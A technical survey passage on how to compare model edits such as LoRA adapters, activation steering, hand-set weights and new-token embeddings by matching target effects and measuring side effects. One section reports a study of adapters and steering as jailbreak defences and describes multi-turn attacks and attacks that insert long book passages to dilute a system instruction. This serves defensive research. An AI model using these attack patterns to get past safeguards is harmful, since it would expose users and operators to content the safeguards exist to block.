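Suppose edit A shifts the log-odds by 2 with a KL of 0.04, and edit B shifts them by 1 with a KL of 0.02. B has half of A's KL at these strengths, but twice A's KL (0.08) when it is doubled to match A's effect, because the KL of a small edit grows roughly with the square of its strength. Larger edits don't follow this rule, so their effect and KL have to be measured at several strengths. The curves of KL against effect may cross, in which case neither edit is better overall.

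Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew curves of this kind for Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. They compared 23 methods, including LoRA, SFT, written instructions and many forms of activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. Each method had to make the model express a given concept, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 2. For side effects, the researchers took the loss on eleven measures, such as fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, divided each by the range of its scale, and averaged the results.

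Side effects generally rose with the target effect. Any steering method that had a larger target effect than a well-written instruction also had a larger average side effect. But an average of 0.09 could mean a slight loss on everything or the complete loss of one ability.

The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B-it at one strength per method. "Gain" is the rise in the concept score and "loss" is the fall in the answers' relevance to the question, both on scales from 0 to 2. FLAS is a steering method in which a separate network computes the change in activations.

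| Method | Gain, English | Loss, English | Gain, four other languages | Loss, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| SFT (13 concepts, not 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

In English, LoRA and FLAS have almost the same target effect, but FLAS reduces relevance by more than twice as much. In the other languages their target effects no longer match, because the gain from FLAS falls by more than half. A match therefore applies only to the prompts used to make it. The English figures may also be slightly too favourable, since Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same English prompts, as they acknowledge.

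An adapter is easy to scale because it already has a multiplier, $\alpha/r$, in front of $BA$. Halving the multiplier halves the correction for every input, with no retraining. At low strengths, the adapter is best kept separate from the model, because merging it into a bf16 file would round away many of the changes.

Scaling makes less sense for weights set by hand. If an edit sets a weight to zero, applying it at half strength halves the weight, but applying it at double strength restores the weight's original size with the opposite sign, which isn't a more thorough removal. One of Kundu's edits multiplied the final gain by 0.6. At 2.5 times its strength, that part of the edit would make the gain zero and every token equally likely. Edits like these may have only one meaningful strength, so each appears on the plot as a single point, as a written instruction does. A researcher can still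 compare such an edit fairly with an adapter by scaling the adapter until its target effect matches the fixed edit's.

### Controls

The basic control is a random edit, which can be made by shuffling the rows of $\Delta W$ and then its columns. The entries keep their values, so the number of changed entries, the Frobenius norm and the L1 norm stay the same. The singular values don't change either, so the rank and the spectral norm also stay the same. The same method works for an edit of five entries and for a full adapter.

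Shuffling only the rows of $\Delta W$ is a stricter control, because the correction $\Delta W x$ keeps its length on every input but points in a different direction. If the original edit works and the shuffled one doesn't, the reason can't be that the original acted on unusually large activations. Either control needs several random draws, because the result of a single draw may be due to chance.

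Random weight changes are a weak control for a trained edit, because training on almost any text changes a model's style and format. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained one adapter to make a model follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and a second as a control. The first was trained on about 18,000 documents that Claude Opus 5 generated from the constitution, and the control on another 18,000 that it generated from a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. The control adapter made models easier to jailbreak, so comparing the constitutional adapter only with the original model would have understated the effect of the values in its training data.

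Each size of edit also needs its own learning rate, as the Thinking Machines experiments showed. Comparisons need several seeds too, because differences between edits can be smaller than those between repeated runs, as with the LoRA runs on OLMo-1B. Finally, the prompts used to choose the strength or the best checkpoint should differ from those used for the reported scores.

### Effect per parameter

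Dividing an edit's effect by its number of parameters doesn't remove the need for this matching, as the GRPO results of Sehanobish and Lovering for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K show. The full adapter has 20.6 million entries in $B$ alone.

| Trained entries | Gain, points | Gain per million entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, chosen by gradient | 54.7 | 5,470 |
| 10,000, random | 0.3 | 30 |
| Full adapter, 20.6 million | 53.3 | 2.6 |

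The chosen entries and the full adapter have nearly the same effect, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 2,100. The random entries have almost no effect, yet their ratio is nearly 12 times that of the full adapter, so ranking edits by this ratio would put the random entries above the full adapter.

Parameters contribute unequally, although the ratio assumes they contribute about equally. In these models, the top 0.05% of the entries in $B$ accounted for roughly 8% to 15% of the squared gradient, or 160 to 300 times their proportional share. Adding the other 99.95% to the edit therefore increases the denominator far more than the numerator.

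Effect per parameter also falls as an edit gains parameters and improves, because the effect levels off. In the main TinyLoRA experiment by Morris and colleagues, the gain per parameter was 4 points with one parameter, 1.2 with 13 and 0.16 with 120, so the ratio favours the smallest edit. A plot of effect against parameter count shows the same information without this bias.

### Weights and activations on one log-odds scale

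In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues compared three interventions in a single layer: retraining the whole down matrix, training a LoRA on the same matrix, and adding a steering vector to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B-it, that matrix has about 51 million weights and the vector has 3,584 numbers.

They measured effects with pairs of prewritten answers to the same question, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, the two measures are

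$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

Preference is the target effect. Utility is meant to show whether the model can still write a sensible answer of either kind. For example, suppose the two kinds of answer each start with a probability of 0.02, and an edit changes these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001. Preference rises from 0 to 3.4, while utility falls from −3.2 to −3.4.

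When the researchers varied the strength, all three interventions produced curves of similar shape. Preference rose linearly at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. The researchers hypothesise that utility falls because strong interventions push activations outside the region that later layers can handle. The curves they derive from this hypothesis fit the data closely, usually with an $R^2$ above 0.95. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

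They also tested the answers that the models wrote. These scores combine concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, for interventions trained with SFT:

| Intervention | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Whole down matrix | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA on that matrix | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |

The vector matched the whole matrix in Gemma and clearly beat it in Qwen, with less than a ten-thousandth of the parameters. But the researchers used only 80 test questions per model, and the ranking depended on how they trained the interventions. With the researchers' own training method, LoRA and the vector were almost equal in Qwen, at 1.64 and 1.65.

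The log-odds scale has two weaknesses as a common measure. First, utility counts only the two prewritten answers, so it falls if an edit makes the model favour a third answer that is just as good. Second, the strength $m$, unlike preference and utility, doesn't mean the same thing for every intervention. At $m = 1$ an adapter has its trained strength, but a vector's strength depends on the length chosen for it. To compare the utility that edits lose, it is therefore better to plot utility against preference than to plot either against $m$.

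### Adapters, steering and instructions as defences

Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted their control adapter from the constitutional one, leaving a single adapter with about 426,000 parameters. They did the same with a steering method that has about 330,000 parameters and adds a learned vector at each layer, whose strength depends on the activations. They compared both with a fixed vector that promotes refusal and with two system prompts. Most of their results are for Qwen3.5-4B, with three seeds for each trained intervention.

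The target effect was the rise in the defence success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that failed. The defences performed about equally well on short attacks. When the researchers inserted long passages from books between the system instruction and the attack, the instruction stopped working and eventually did worse than no defence. In attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the constitutional interventions raised the success rate by about 15 points, and subtracting the control increased this to about 30, more than three times the effect of the refusal vector.

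This comparison is useful because the side effects were roughly matched. At their standard strengths, the subtracted interventions and the refusal vector all raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. On multi-turn attacks, the subtracted adapter beat the refusal vector at every strength tested. The learned steering beat the refusal vector only at or above the strength it was trained at, where it also refused more harmless requests.

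The curves include only one side effect. The adapter and the learned steering also lowered scores on coding and tool use, by amounts that varied between seeds, and a curve based on those scores might look different. In three other model families, the benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent. The study did not test attackers who can optimise against the adapter, or compare the adapters with training the whole model on the same documents.

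### A new word against an adapter

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) added a made-up word to Mistral-7B-Instruct's vocabulary as a new token. They trained only that token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that using the word in a request would produce a short answer. A second word stood for answers suitable for children. For comparison, they trained rank-8 adapters with 3.4 million parameters on the same example answers.

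Park and colleagues measure gap closure, the percentage of the difference between the original model's score and the training answers' score that a method removes. The original model's answers averaged 303 words and the training answers 41. With the new word, the average was 53 words, a gap closure of 95.5%. With the adapter, it was 346 words, a gap closure of −16.5%, because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The adapter's median answer had 75.5 words, which Park and colleagues convert to a gap closure of 86.9%, although this compares a median with averages. For child-friendly answers, the new word closed 69% of the gap and the adapter 60%.

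These results don't show that a new word is better than a well-trained adapter. Both methods used the same learning rate and other settings, and the researchers did not tune them for the adapter. They acknowledge that the adapter's repetition limits the comparison. The prompts also differed, because only the new-word model received a request for a particular kind of answer. An ordinary written instruction, without any training, closed 95% of the gap for short answers and 86% for child-friendly ones.

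A user can get the original model's behaviour by leaving the new word out of the prompt, whereas the adapter affects every answer until someone removes it. None of these scores measure this advantage of the new word.

### The scopes side by side

The following table lists edits from across the literature, with NR meaning not reported. Where possible, the counts of changed entries come from the sizes of the edited matrices, before rounding. Only rows with the same model and the same tests can be compared directly. The only such pairs are the chosen entries and full adapter in Qwen2.5-3B, and the adapter and new word in Mistral-7B. The norm is missing most often, although anyone with the original and edited weights could calculate it in minutes.

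| Edit and model | Trained parameters | Changed entries | Norm of the change | Target effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three super weights removed, Llama-3-8B (Subramanian and colleagues) | None | 3 | NR | None intended | ARC-Easy 80.8% → 25.1% |
| One down column set by an AI, Qwen3.5-0.8B (Hu, Tang and colleagues) | None | 1,023 | 1, from its formula | MATH-500 +29.45 points | SciBench +20.10 points |
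| Python neurons, Llama-3.1-8B (Yin and colleagues) | About 38 million | About 38 million | NR | Python 36% → 46% | Go 48% → 38% |
| 10,000 chosen adapter entries, Qwen2.5-3B (Sehanobish and Lovering) | 10,000 | Up to 33 million | NR for this run | GSM8K 62.1% → 70.6% | MATH-500 +4.8 points |
| Full adapter, Qwen2.5-3B (Sehanobish and Lovering) | 33 million in $B$, plus those in $A$ | About 2.8 billion | NR for this run | GSM8K 62.1% → 71.9% | MATH-500 −14.8 points |
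| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Morris and colleagues) | 13 | About 6.5 billion | NR | GSM8K 76% → 91%, baseline disputed | NR for this run |
| Constitutional adapter minus control, Qwen3.5-4B (Lowet and Kurzeja) | 426,000 | About 84 million | NR | Multi-turn defence, about +30 points | Refusals of harmless requests, +10 to 18 points |
| Rank-8 adapter, Mistral-7B (Park and colleagues) | 3.4 million | About 671 million | NR | Median answer 75.5 words; original's mean 303 | Some endless repetition |
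| New word, Mistral-7B (Park and colleagues) | 4,096 | None; 4,096 added | NR | Mean answer 303 → 53 words | None expected unless the prompt contains the word |
| SFT, Gemma-2-2B-it (Yang and colleagues) | About 2.6 billion | NR | NR | Concept score +1.17 out of 2 | Relevance −0.68 out of 2 |
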